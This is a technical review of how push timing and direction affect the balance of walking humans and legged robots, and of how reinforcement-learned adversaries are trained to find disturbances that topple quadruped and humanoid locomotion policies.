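A push is late if the walker can no longer change where the foot will land. Vlutters, Van Asseldonk and van der Kooij (2018), in *Foot Placement Modulation Diminishes for Perturbations Near Foot Contact*, measured when that happens in people. Two motors pushed ten volunteers at the pelvis for 150 milliseconds, with a force of 8 or 16 percent of body weight. These pushes would change the speed of a freely moving body by about 0.12 and 0.24 m/s. The pushes started at the beginning of single support, or one third or two thirds of the way through it. The volunteers walked slowly, at roughly 0.6 m/s, with their arms crossed so they could not use them for balance.

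After an early sideways push, people moved their landing foot in the direction of the push, and farther after a stronger push. When the push came two thirds of the way through single support, about 0.15 seconds before touchdown, the foot landed in about the same place relative to the body as it did without a push. Pushes a third of the way through left 0.3 seconds before touchdown. Vlutters and colleagues conclude that a person needs between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds to redirect a foot. They also cite an earlier estimate by Hof and colleagues of at least 0.28 seconds for a correct sideways placement.

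They then checked the capture-point formula against these steps. According to the formula, the distance from the body to the point of support should increase in proportion to the body's speed, with a slope of 1.49 in the study's scaled units. The table gives the slopes they measured for sideways pushes.

| Start of the push | Time left before touchdown | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|
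| Start of single support | about 0.45 s | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| One third through | about 0.3 s | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Two thirds through | about 0.15 s | 0.09 | 1.44 |

People followed the formula closely on the first step after an early push, but after a late push they hardly followed it until the second step, when the slope returned almost to the predicted value. Second-step slopes were low after earlier pushes, probably because these people had mostly recovered and were returning to the middle of the treadmill.

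Afschrift, Pitto and colleagues (2018) traced part of this delay to the hips in *Modulation of gluteus medius activity reflects the potential of the muscle*. Eighteen people walked at 1.1 m/s while the treadmill platform shifted sideways at 7.5, 22.5, 37.5 or 52.5 percent of the stride. The researchers recorded the activity of the gluteus medius, a muscle at the side of the hip that moves the leg outward, and added the recorded response of one muscle at a time to a simulation of each person's gait. The response of the swinging leg's muscle moved the foot by 1 cm about 0.26 seconds after the shift began. The standing leg's muscle, which can move the swing foot by tilting the pelvis, took 0.36 seconds.

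These delays match the muscles people used. At this speed a stride lasts about 1.1 seconds, so a shift at 7.5 percent leaves nearly half a second before the swinging foot lands. Both muscles have time to act, and some people used one, some the other and some both. A shift at 22.5 percent leaves about 0.3 seconds, which is enough for the swinging leg's muscle but not the standing leg's, and people responded only with the swinging leg. At 37.5 percent, with about 0.14 seconds left, neither muscle can move the foot in time, and the response came from the hip of the leg that would swing next.

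Comparisons between walkers should therefore use the time left before touchdown rather than the percentage of the gait cycle. One of the G1 policies described earlier keeps each foot in the air for only about 0.12 seconds, which is too short for a person to redirect the foot during the swing in which the push came. The robot reacts much faster than a person because it issues a new command every 20 milliseconds, but its motors still need time to move the leg. Vlutters and colleagues argue that no walking speed can be called strictly more stable than another, because changing speed changes how long each phase of the gait lasts.

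### Direction reverses the pattern

Timing mattered much less for pushes from the front or back. In the experiment by Vlutters and colleagues, these pushes typically changed where the foot landed by about 1 cm, regardless of when they came. People responded to them mostly during double support, by shifting their weight between the front and back foot. Leestma and colleagues also found that forward and backward slides caused the smallest deviations. Testing only with pushes from behind could easily miss a vulnerable window that a sideways push would reveal.

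People had the most difficulty with late disturbances that tipped them toward the swinging leg. Of the 27 jumps that Leestma and colleagues recorded, 25 followed slides that tipped the person that way, either directly sideways or diagonally backward. In the study by Vlutters and colleagues, the stronger late push in this direction was the only condition without a typical response across the group. Some people pivoted on the foot that had just landed, turning first on the toes and then on the heel to move their support sideways. Others stepped across behind that foot, and one person used both methods and also crossed in front.

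In the pendulum model, a push toward the swinging leg just before touchdown is so difficult to recover from because there may be no time for a wider step. The foot then lands in its usual place and the body carries on over it. The other leg has to cross the one that has just landed, as it would after a push in the direction in which the legs collide. Vlutters and colleagues call a push toward the swinging leg "outward", but Khadiv and colleagues use that word for the opposite direction.

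Afschrift and colleagues found that the direction in which people adjusted their step depended on when the platform shifted. All the shifts they analysed tipped the person to the right. When the shift came early, with the right leg in the air, people placed the right foot wider than usual. When it came at 52.5 percent of the stride, the right foot was already down, and they brought the left foot closer to it. In the simulations, the left hip muscle opposed this narrow step by holding the left foot away from the standing leg. This reduced the margin of balance but kept the legs from hitting each other.

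Early in swing, a push away from the swinging leg is the hardest to recover from, because the robot or person must immediately cross their legs. The simulated walker of Kumar and colleagues could survive only very weak pushes of this kind. The most dangerous direction can therefore reverse within a step, so a test that pushes in the same direction at every phase will mismeasure the size of the vulnerable window.

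A platform slide differs slightly from a push. When the platform starts to move, it affects the walker like a push in the opposite direction, and when it stops, it acts like a second push that cancels the first one's impulse. Their effects on balance don't cancel, because by then the foot has moved relative to the body and the effect of the first push has had longer to grow. The start of a slide is also less sharply defined in time than the start of a short push. The slides and the pelvis pushes agree on late sideways disturbances, and that agreement is more convincing than the exact percentages from either.

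### A biped robot that plans its steps

*Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* reports phase tests on Cassie, a two-legged robot, with two controllers that plan footsteps from equations instead of a trained network. The first controller's tests were all in simulation. They instantly changed the robot's velocity in one of 12 directions, at 0, 30, 60 or 90 percent of a step, to find the largest change from which it could recover. In this study, a step runs from the middle of one stance to the middle of the next, and the feet switch at 50 percent.

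Cassie began the step on its right leg, so a velocity change to the left required a wide step and one to the right required crossing its legs. It coped better with changes to the left near mid-stance, at 0 and 90 percent, and with changes to the right closer to the switch of feet, at 30 and 60 percent. By then its body is moving left toward the next foot, so a change to the right reduces that speed and a change to the left adds to it. The volunteers on the treadmills had the same trouble with late pushes toward the swinging leg.

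A further 100 trials used diagonal velocity changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m/s at phases spread across the gait. Cassie reliably recovered from the smallest changes. Failures with the larger ones clustered in the first and last 10 percent of each right-leg step and between 40 and 60 percent of the way through each left-leg step. The dissertation's explanation is that the body was already moving quickly in the direction of the disturbance. That makes sense around the switch of feet, but less so around mid-stance, when a pendulum moves forward most slowly and the normal gait has no sideways speed. The clusters are therefore good evidence that timing mattered for this controller, but weaker evidence of why it mattered.

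The second controller recalculates the next steps, including their durations, 50 times a second. Its 432 simulated trials applied pushes of 80 to 400 N to the pelvis from 12 directions, at 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent of a step. A robot passed if it recovered within two steps. This controller withstood larger forces than the older ones tested alongside it. One of the older controllers follows a regular repeating gait and can adjust the duration of only one step, which, according to the dissertation, is why it recovers poorly from pushes late in the gait cycle. Part of the danger of a late push therefore comes from the controller, as the pendulum calculations with fixed step times also suggested.

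The physical Cassie then walked on the same kind of moving platform that Leestma and colleagues used for people. The platform shifted by 10 to 20 cm in 12 directions, at the same four phases as the simulated pushes. Cassie failed only once, after a 20 cm shift in late stance, because recovering would have taken it off the treadmill. A single failure with that cause is almost no evidence about whether the robot has a weak phase. Finding one would require shifts large enough to make the robot fall regularly at some phases and not at others.

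### Few tests of learned policies

Only one of these walkers, trained by Kumar and colleagues, used a policy learned by reinforcement learning. It was a simulated human wearing an assistive device, and its policy was trained to imitate recorded human walking and received the current phase as an input. Most current robots have different bodies and gaits, and their policies often have no phase input. The experiments on people and Cassie make it likely that these policies are also sensitive to timing, but they don't show at which phase a given policy is weakest or how much weaker it is then.

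None of the walkers had four legs, so these measurements do not support the earlier calculation that a late push is not especially dangerous to a trotting robot. The results for bipeds are a poor substitute because a trotting robot may not need to redirect a foot to recover. Testing the calculation would require pushing a trotting robot at points throughout the trot cycle, in enough directions to cover both diagonals.

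In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the phases and directions, and most tested only three or four phases. The vulnerable window in the worked pendulum example covers about a quarter of a step, so four evenly spaced tests would hit it about once and could miss a narrower window. An adversary that can push at any moment can reach the phases these tests skipped. It can also push again before the robot has recovered, whereas the people on the treadmills had at least several seconds between disturbances. Cassie's first controller treats push recovery as a game against a hostile environment, but its planner allows for at most one push every two steps.

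## How an adversary learns when and where to push

A *learned adversary* is a second neural network that finds harmful pushes by trial and error. Its training rewards it for making a fixed walking policy fall, within set limits on the disturbance. The method goes back to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which trained a simulated robot and its adversary in turns and gave the adversary the negative of the robot's reward.

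### The robot and its policy as one environment

The designers first freeze the walking policy, so that its weights no longer change. Each simulated time step, typically 0.02 seconds, then runs as follows:

1. The walking policy reads its sensors and issues joint targets, just as it would on the robot.
2. The adversary reads the robot's state and outputs a disturbance, such as a horizontal force on the torso.
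3. The simulator applies the disturbance, within the allowed limits, and works out the robot's next state.
4. The adversary receives a reward. If the robot has fallen, the episode ends and a new one begins.

If $s_t$ is the robot's state, $\pi$ the frozen policy and $d_t$ the disturbance, the next state follows

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\ \pi(s_t),\ d_t)$$

Because $\pi$ is fixed, the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance. Choosing the pushes is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and PPO can solve it the way it trains a walking policy, with pushes in place of joint targets. The designers only need to run the policy many times in simulation, without looking inside it. Shi and colleagues used the same method to topple a simulated quadruped whose controller plans its movements from equations and contains no neural network.

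The main targets were two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was the simple policy described earlier. The other, by Miki and colleagues, could handle caves and snowy mountains. A team had used it in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. In both cases the adversary received the same inputs as the policy it attacked.

| | Simple policy | Miki policy |
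|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 48 numbers: command, tilt, body velocity, joint angles and speeds, last joint targets | The same 48, plus terrain heights, recent joint history and the gait clock, 341 in all |
| Disturbance | Horizontal force on the torso, up to 100 N per axis | Velocity commands up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s, errors of up to 3° in the sensed orientation, forces of up to 15 N on the feet |

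A force of 100 N for one time step delivers only 2 N·s, enough to change the speed of a 50 kg robot by 0.04 m/s. The adversary therefore has to push over many time steps to have much effect. But nothing limits the total impulse, so the adversary can push constantly and does not have to choose when to push.

Against the Miki policy, Shi and colleagues also limited how fast the disturbance could change, to a tenth of its maximum per time step. It needs at least 0.2 seconds to build from zero to full strength, so an attack that has to peak at a particular moment must start well before it. Swinging from one extreme to the other takes at least 0.4 seconds, as long as a whole trot cycle in Banuş and colleagues' controller.

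### Where the timing comes from

The adversary can read where the Miki policy is in its stepping cycle directly from the 13 gait-clock numbers. The simple policy has no clock, but an adversary can still work out the phase from the joints. If a knee is bent while the leg moves forward, for example, that leg's foot is in mid-swing.

Suppose pushes to the left often lead to a fall when the right foot is about to land, but rarely do at other times. At first the adversary pushes roughly at random, and some of its left pushes happen to come just before the right foot lands. Those pushes turn out better for the adversary than expected, so PPO makes a left push more likely in similar states. The network learns to push left at that moment without being given a rule about touchdown.

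Pinto and colleagues saw an early case of this in a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary, which could apply forces to the robot's foot, pushed horizontally against the robot's motion while the foot was in the air. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed against gravity, which reduced the friction under the foot. The designers had programmed neither behaviour. Their evidence is two illustrations, and they did not measure how much the change of tactics contributed to the attack.

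That measurement matters because an adversary's pushes will follow the gait even if their timing doesn't help topple the robot. The robot's joints go through nearly the same states in every cycle, so a network that takes those states as input will produce nearly the same forces each time. A plot of pushes that rise and fall with the steps only confirms that the pushes depend on the network's inputs.

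Some attacks work with much cruder timing. Shi and colleagues trained one adversary without access to joint states and let it change its output only five times a second, to match what a person with a joystick could see and do. It could push the torso and alter the robot's sideways and turning commands. It still toppled the robot running the simple policy in 1.38 seconds on average, enough time for about seven output changes. The torso rocks with every step, so this adversary may have had some information about the gait phase, but it could not have timed its attack to a window much shorter than 0.2 seconds.

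An adversary can also learn to prepare an attack. One adversary with access to the terrain heights turned the robot into position at the edge of a staircase, then made it fall. On flat ground it attacked without turning the robot. The turn does no damage by itself, so the adversary can learn it only if training credits actions for their later effects.

### A penalty for every step the robot stays up

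In 2024, Shi and colleagues trained their adversaries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\big)\Big] \;-\; \kappa \prod_i \lVert \theta_i \rVert_\infty$$

The first term, $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$, is 1 for every time step on which the robot has not failed, so the adversary loses a point per step until the robot falls or its body hits something. The adversary therefore does best by toppling the robot quickly. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the adversary loses about 39 points when the robot falls after one second, 63 when it falls after two, and 100 when it never falls.

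Falls are rare at the start of training, so a penalty that only stops at a fall gives the adversary little to learn from. The auxiliary reward gives it partial credit:

$$r^{\text{aux}} = c_1\, g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_j^{\lim}} - 1\Big)$$

Here $g_z$ is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as it tips over, $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ measure how fast the body is rolling and pitching, and the last term adds up how far each motor's torque exceeds its limit. For one set of attacks, Shi and colleagues set the weights to 0.1, 0.05 and 5. A single motor running 20 percent over its limit earns the adversary one point, which cancels the penalty for that step. The balance between the terms is therefore delicate, because if an adversary could keep several motors overloaded without a fall, this objective would reward it for keeping the robot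 on its feet. With these weights, the adversary still learned to cause falls.

This objective does not penalize force. In the pendulum model, a push moves the capture point in proportion to its force, so if pushing left helps at some moment, pushing left twice as hard helps twice as much. The best force is therefore always the largest one allowed, and the adversary only has to choose the direction. Shi and colleagues found that adversaries trained by plain reinforcement learning did behave like this, jumping back and forth between the two extremes, a pattern engineers call *bang-bang* control. Such an attack can be timed only through when it switches direction.

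Real disturbances rarely keep flipping between positive and negative. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements and found errors of almost 3 degrees on flat ground, but the errors did not flip in this way. They therefore added the last term of the objective, a *Lipschitz penalty*. A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. For the kind of network they used, it cannot exceed the product of one number per layer, $\lVert \theta_i \rVert_\infty$, which measures how much that layer can amplify its input. If three layers have values of 4, 3 and 2, the product is 24, and halving each value cuts it to 3. The weight $\kappa$ sets how strongly training favours a small product, and so a smoother attack.

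The penalty makes precise timing harder, but more so in some phases of the gait than in others. It limits how much the force can change for a given change in the robot's state, rather than per second. In the middle of stance, the joints move gradually, so the force must change gradually too. At touchdown, the joint speeds can jump within a few milliseconds, which allows the force to jump as well. A smoothed adversary may therefore make its sharpest changes around touchdown only because its inputs change most there.

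Smoothness also describes sensor errors better than it describes pushes. When a robot is kicked or bumps into a table, the force appears almost at once, so a smoothed adversary could miss weaknesses to such impacts.

### Why reversing the walking reward produced no falls

Pinto and colleagues' simpler reward is the walking policy's own reward with its sign reversed. Shi and colleagues tried it, and also removed parts of their own objective one at a time. The middle column of the table gives the number of training iterations before the adversary's behaviour settled.

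| Adversary's objective | Iterations | Robot falls? |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 240 | Yes |
| Walking reward with its sign reversed | 320 | No |
| No penalty for staying up | 280 | No |
| No tilt and shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| No torque term | 720 | Yes |

With the reversed reward, the adversary made the robot track its commanded speed badly and use more torque, but never made it fall. The walking reward contains many penalties, and Shi and colleagues point out that a fall brings a reward of 0, while a robot that keeps walking badly can keep collecting penalties.

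Suppose an adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. If it can make the robot walk so badly that the robot's reward is −0.2 per step, the adversary gains 0.2 per step, or 200 points over 1,000 steps without discounting. Toppling the robot would end those gains. But if the robot still receives 0.2 per step when walking badly, the adversary loses 0.2 per step until the robot falls. A reversed reward can therefore work when the walking reward stays positive under attack. That may be why it suited Pinto and colleagues, whose hopping robot collected about 3,600 points per episode when it performed well.

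Removing the penalty for the robot staying up creates the same problem in another form, because the adversary is rewarded for shaking the robot and straining its motors, and a fall ends that reward. The penalty gives the adversary a reason to cause falls, while the tilt, shaking and torque terms mainly speed up learning. Without those terms, training took about three times as long but still produced falls. Shi and colleagues report only one number for each version, so the difference between 650 and 720 iterations may not be meaningful.

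A reversed reward also affects when the adversary pushes. Rewarding it for bad walking does not train it to find the moment when the robot is easiest to topple, because it gets more reward from steady disturbances that don't make the robot fall.

### A price for force

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, made force expensive. Their adversary, which they call a disturber, pushes the body of a quadruped with up to 100 N in any direction. Its goal is to maximize

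$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(C_t - \eta\, \lVert d_t \rVert\big)\Big]$$

The cost $C_t$ is the gap between the highest possible task reward and the reward the robot got, so it grows when the robot misses its commanded speed, tilts or drops too low. The disturber loses $\eta$ for every newton it applies. The method's name comes from H-infinity control, in which engineers design controllers around the worst possible ratio of error to disturbance.

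Suppose that each extra newton adds $g$ to the cost at some moment. The disturber then gains $(g - \eta)\lVert d \rVert$ from a push, so it should use full force when $g$ is larger than $\eta$ and no force when $g$ is smaller. With the penalty $\eta$, the disturber chooses between pushing and waiting rather than between pushing left and right, and it should wait whenever the robot is hard to disturb. In practice the cost levels off once the robot is far from its commanded speed, so the disturber also has less reason to keep pushing a robot already in serious trouble.

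After every round of training, Long and colleagues moved the force penalty $\eta$ a tenth of the way toward the latest ratio of total cost to total force. If the average cost is 0.3 per step and the average force is 60 N, that ratio is 0.005 per newton. With $\eta$ at that value, a 100 N push has to raise the cost by at least 0.5 to offset its penalty. The total cost includes errors that the robot would have made without any push, so $\eta$ can exceed the cost that a typical newton of force adds, which favours weak or rare pushes.

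The disturber's training is a bigger obstacle to good timing. Although the formula adds up costs over time, the training treated each push as a one-step decision and gave the disturber credit only for the cost in the same time step. But a push that leads to a fall usually does little damage at first, and the disturber gets no credit for the damage that develops later. This favours moments when a push does immediate damage, which may not be when a push is most likely to cause a fall. The disturber also could not learn a manoeuvre like the turn at the stairs, which does its damage only later.

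Long and colleagues trained the disturber and the walking policy together and, unlike Shi and colleagues, wanted disturbances from which the robot could still recover. To compare finished policies, they froze each one and trained a new disturber against it from scratch.

### A price for each attacked step

The selective attack of Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Keep on Going*, published in 2026, makes the choice of moment explicit. At every time step, the adversary outputs a disturbance and a switch $b_t$, which is 1 to apply the disturbance and 0 to leave the robot alone. Ideally the adversary would have a fixed number of attacked steps per episode. Because a strict limit is awkward to train with, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a price $\lambda$ for each attacked step:

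$$\max\ \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big] - \lambda \sum_t b_t$$

In the 2025 version of their work, Zhang and colleagues spell out the attack reward $R_t$, which combines a bonus for a fall with terms for tilt, roll and pitch speed, and vertical speed.

The adversary should attack at a given step only if doing so raises its expected total reward by more than the penalty $\lambda$. If a fall were worth 100 points and $\lambda$ were 1, it would attack whenever that made a fall more than one percentage point more likely. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 would raise that threshold to five percentage points. When $\lambda$ is high, the adversary attacks only at the steps where attacking helps it most, provided that training has found them.

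The objective also lets the adversary wait. It has no discount, so a fall earns the same bonus in the first second as in the tenth. The objective of Shi and colleagues instead deducts a point for every step of waiting and doesn't penalize pushes made in the meantime.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on a simulated G1, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10 made the adversary attack a smaller share of steps. A value near 0.1 worked best for improving the walking policy. At lower values the adversary wasted attacks on stable states, and at higher values it attacked too rarely to be useful. The best value depends on how many points a fall is worth, so it won't carry over to another project.

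The attacks concentrated at particular moments. In one example, the adversary left the robot alone on flat ground but attacked a few times as it was about to climb stairs, and the robot fell. The adversary also attacked more during harder tasks, such as dancing, than during simple walking. The attacks therefore varied with the terrain and the task. Zhang and colleagues did not sort them by gait phase, so we can't tell whether the adversary also preferred swing or touchdown.

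The adversary could falsify the robot's sensor readings and terrain heights, alter its joint commands, and change the stiffness, damping and torque of its motors, but none of these disturbances was a push. In the 2025 version, one switch turns them all on or off together, so the adversary cannot, for example, falsify the sensors early in a step and weaken the motors late. That version also uses the Lipschitz penalty of Shi and colleagues. The penalty smooths the disturbance, but the switch can still start or stop it within a single time step, which restores some of the sharp timing lost to smoothing.

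Zhang and colleagues kept part of the reversed walking reward. Their adversary maximizes its own expected reward minus the walking policy's expected reward, so it benefits from both bad walking and falls. They argue that an adversary trained only on the reversed reward may stop improving and leave the walking policy with too weak an opponent. Like Pinto and colleagues, they train the two in turns, keeping the walking policy fixed while the adversary learns.

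### Short bursts or steady pressure

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, did away with the separate price. They point out that an adversary whose only goal is to raise the cost can always do so by pushing harder, which destabilizes training. Theirs instead maximizes the ratio of the total cost to the total *squared* force:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t \lVert w_t \rVert^2\big]}$$

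where $c_t$ is the cost and $w_t$ the force. Doubling every push makes the bottom of the ratio four times as large, so it pays only if the cost more than quadruples. There is no price to tune. Their earlier method had subtracted a squared-force penalty from the reward and adjusted its weight during training.

Whether a rule penalizes force, squared force or attacked steps affects how long the adversary's pushes last. Suppose an adversary can deliver 1.6 N·s either as 80 N for one 0.02-second time step or as 20 N for four. The table applies each rule to these two pushes, ignoring the discount.

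| Rule | 80 N for one step | 20 N for four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues: force is free | 0 | 0 |
| Long and colleagues: price per newton | 80η | 80η |
| Zhang and colleagues: price per attacked step | λ | 4λ |
| Lee and Lee: squared force | 6,400 | 1,600 |

A penalty on each attacked step favours short, strong bursts, which suit a narrow vulnerable window. A penalty on squared force favours weaker, longer pushes, and a penalty per newton favours neither. Two adversaries trained with different penalties could therefore attack the same policy with quite different timing.

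Lee and Lee tested their method only on simulated pendulums balanced on carts, where the adversary pushed the pole sideways. The method clearly outperformed the alternatives on a double pendulum but not on a single one. Neither task has a gait, so the experiments don't show how the ratio would affect the timing of pushes on a walking robot.

### What one training run can miss

Shi and colleagues found that each training run converged on a single kind of attack, even when the policy had several weaknesses. Changing the weights of the auxiliary terms led to other failures. With all three weights at zero, the adversary made the robot's body collide with one of its front legs. With only the torque term, at a weight of 20, it overloaded a knee motor as a single foot touched down. Retraining from different random initial network weights can also produce a different attack, but gives the designer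 less control over which one.

If the adversary makes the robot fall, the policy has a weakness within the budget. The smallest disturbance that worked is an upper limit on the policy's worst-case robustness, since another adversary might need less. A run without a fall is much harder to interpret, because the policy may be safe, or the adversary may have had the wrong reward, too little training, or an output too smooth to hit the necessary window in the gait cycle.

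## Attacks on robust quadruped and humanoid policies

Shi and colleagues began with the easier of their two targets, the simple ANYmal policy, which has no view of the terrain. In simulation, they commanded it to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s and compared their learned adversary with four push tests common in robotics research. All five pushed the torso horizontally, with at most 100 N along each axis.

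| Source of the push | How the force varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | One random force, held constant | No falls |
| Test 2 | Random forces, one every 2 seconds | No falls |
| Test 3 | Full-strength forces in random directions, one every 2 seconds | No falls |
| Test 4 | One impact lasting 0.2 seconds | No falls |
| Learned adversary | A force chosen from the robot's state at every time step | Robot always falls |

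The four tests produced no falls in 1,000 trials, so the true failure rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3 percent. If the trials were split equally among the tests, the rate for each test is unlikely to be above about 1.2 percent.

Greater force doesn't explain the difference, because the third test always pushed at full strength and the robot kept walking. If each push lasted until the next one, that test delivered 200 N·s along an axis, ten times the 20 N·s push in the earlier examples. The adversary succeeded even though it could push only forward, backward or to one side in this experiment.

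The adversary still differed from the tests in two ways. Its force could change at every time step, while the forces in the tests changed at most once every two seconds, and its force depended on what the robot was doing. None of the tests used a random force that changed as fast as the adversary's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the force quickly from the effect of adapting it to the robot's behavior.

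In another experiment, Shi and colleagues planted a weakness to test whether an adversary would find it. They trained the same kind of policy with random forces, but only within 45 degrees of the forward-backward line, so its training included no pushes from the side. Tests with constant forces confirmed that the robot was weak sideways. An adversary given no information about this training learned to push sideways, and the robot fell. The attack did not depend on timing, since a constant sideways force was enough to expose the weakness. But the result shows that the method for training adversaries can find a real weakness without being given its direction.

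### A policy that had practised against random forces

The simple policy was trained without random pushes, which could explain its falls. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a similar policy that could sense the terrain, and during training they applied random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. A new adversary with the same 100 N limit still made it fall.

To find out how much training with random forces had helped, the researchers trained a second policy without them and found the lowest limit on attack strength at which an adversary could still topple each policy. An adversary trained at only one limit might do badly at another, so they varied the limit during its training and gave it the current limit as an input. The policy trained with random forces withstood stronger attacks, and the limit at which each policy fell varied with the terrain.

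This is stronger evidence than the fall of the simple policy, because the forces were no larger than those in training. But they may have changed faster than the training forces, which each lasted 0.2 seconds. If this adversary could change its force at every time step, like the first one, it could reverse direction ten times as often as the forces in training. An adversary limited to five changes a second would be a fairer test of this policy. Shi and colleagues built one, but they used it against the simple policy, in a contest with people.

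### One hundred people with joysticks

Engineers often look for weaknesses by hand, shoving the robot or steering it awkwardly, and then adjust the controller. To test how well this works, Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simple policy in simulation. The robot walked on flat ground at a fixed 0.4 m/s. The volunteers could use joysticks to push its torso with up to 100 N per axis and override its sideways and turning commands by up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s. Each had five minutes after learning the controls.

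Three of the 100 succeeded. The table compares them with the slowed adversary described earlier, which had the same powers but no joint readings.

| Attacker | Average time until the fall | Average roll speed during the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Winner 1 | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Winner 2 | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Winner 3 | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned adversary | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

The adversary took about a third as long as the fastest winner and caused more violent falls, with a roll speed of 5.04 rad/s (nearly 290 degrees per second).

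The comparison favors the adversary because it had finished training before the contest, while the volunteers had five minutes to find and exploit a weakness. Some of them might have become much faster with a day of practice. But the comparison also favors the volunteers, because the times leave out the 97 people who never made the robot fall.

Timing was also harder for people because someone watching a screen takes roughly a quarter of a second to react. That is longer than half of a 0.4-second trot cycle, so a volunteer could hit a particular gait phase only by anticipating the rhythm. The slowed adversary had a similar handicap but still won easily. Neither side relied on pushes alone, because both could also steer the robot into situations where it might fall.

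The contest matters most for how developers test their robots. Although this policy had no random-force training, a laboratory could have asked dozens of roboticists to attack it for five minutes each, seen hardly any falls, and concluded that the robot was safe from 100 N pushes.

### Three weak attacks on the DARPA policy

The DARPA policy, by Miki and colleagues, was a much harder target. It rarely fails in the field, and Shi and colleagues kept the disturbances small enough that the robot could plausibly encounter them there. The adversary could alter the commanded velocity, the robot's sensed orientation, and the forces on its feet.

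All three limits are modest. The altered commands are ones an operator might give, and the limit on their rate of change works out to 2.5 m/s². A 3-degree orientation error makes the robot respond to a slope that isn't there. On a real 3-degree slope, gravity would pull a 50 kg robot downhill with about 26 N.

The 15 N foot forces equal only 3 percent of such a robot's weight. They are far too weak to drag a loaded foot across an ordinary floor, but a foot in the air is easier to move. The force takes 0.2 seconds to reach its limit and delivers 1.5 N·s in that time. If the foot and lower leg have an effective mass of 2 kg, as in the earlier example of a trip, that would change their speed by 0.75 m/s if the motors did not resist.

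Shi and colleagues trained a separate adversary for each combination of these disturbances.

| What the adversary could alter | In simulation | On the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | No fall | No test reported |
| Orientation readings | No fall | No test reported |
| Foot forces | No fall | No test reported |
| Commands and orientation | Fall | Lost its balance |
| Commands and foot forces | Fall | No test reported |
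| Orientation and foot forces | Fall | No test reported |
| All three | Fall | No test reported |

The robot withstood each type of disturbance on its own but fell under every pair. Shi and colleagues conclude that an effective attack on such a policy has to combine several types, and they note that well-developed controllers usually fail in practice when several things go wrong at once. A combined attack is also harder to learn because the adversary has more outputs to coordinate, so an easier search alone does not explain its success.

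However, the comparison did not hold the total disturbance constant, because an adversary with two types of disturbance could use each at full strength. Suppose each type can shift the capture point by at most 5 cm, and the robot falls at 8 cm. One type alone would fail, but any two could shift the point 10 cm and topple the robot, even if their effects simply add. Repeating the paired attacks with both limits halved would show whether combining types helps beyond adding more disturbance.

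The third row of the table is the most relevant to small pushes because it shows the only attack on this policy that used forces alone, and that attack failed. The forces had a strict 15 N limit and acted on the feet, so the result is little evidence about a shove to the torso. But in the best-known fall of a highly robust quadruped policy, the attack on the real robot went through its sensors and commands, so it is not an example of a small push toppling a robot.

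### The test on the physical robot

Shi and colleagues altered the commands and orientation readings of a real ANYmal on flat ground, and ran the same attack in simulation. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance in both. They stopped the real runs before the robot hit the ground to protect the hardware. They left forces out of the hardware test because they could not accurately reproduce the simulated ones.

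The attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot when the orientation errors were scaled down to a maximum of 2 degrees. The threshold for this attack is therefore between 2 and 3 degrees, but a new adversary trained with a 2-degree limit might find a different sequence that works.

The agreement between simulation and hardware matters because a simulated adversary can exploit the simulator as well as the policy. If the simulated feet slip too easily or bounce unrealistically, an adversary trained on thousands of falls may learn to rely on that error, and its attack would then fail on a real robot. The hardware test makes it unlikely that the attack on commands and orientation relies on such an error. The attacks with foot forces and all the attacks on the simple policy were run only in simulation, so they could still rely on one.

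A 3-degree error is also realistic, since the robot's orientation estimate was off by nearly that much even on flat ground. Shi and colleagues note that the errors grow on rough or slippery surfaces and when something disturbs the robot. In ordinary use, these errors aren't matched to the robot's movements or combined with badly chosen commands, which probably explains why the policy so seldom fails in the field.

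### Other quadruped controllers

Shi and colleagues also toppled a *model-predictive controller*, which has no neural network. It uses equations of motion to predict the robot's movement a short time ahead, chooses the ground forces that best keep the robot on course, and repeats the calculation as the robot walks. The controller ran on a simulated Unitree A1, a much smaller quadruped than ANYmal. The adversary altered commands and orientation readings, with the same limits and reward as in the attacks on the DARPA policy.

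So the weakness is not unique to learned policies. But the attack was tested on only one open-source controller, originally written for another robot, and it again involved no force, so it doesn't show whether controllers built from equations withstand chosen pushes better or worse than neural networks do.

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes STAR, an attack that alters a policy's sensor readings. In one 2-second sequence, an Aliengo quadruped walked steadily without interference. Under attack, it began to deviate after about 1.5 seconds and was losing its balance by the end. STAR concentrated its changes on the readings for body orientation and the front legs, while an older method spread them more evenly, including over less important readings. STAR's changes also repeated over time, possibly following the robot's steps, according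 to the paper.

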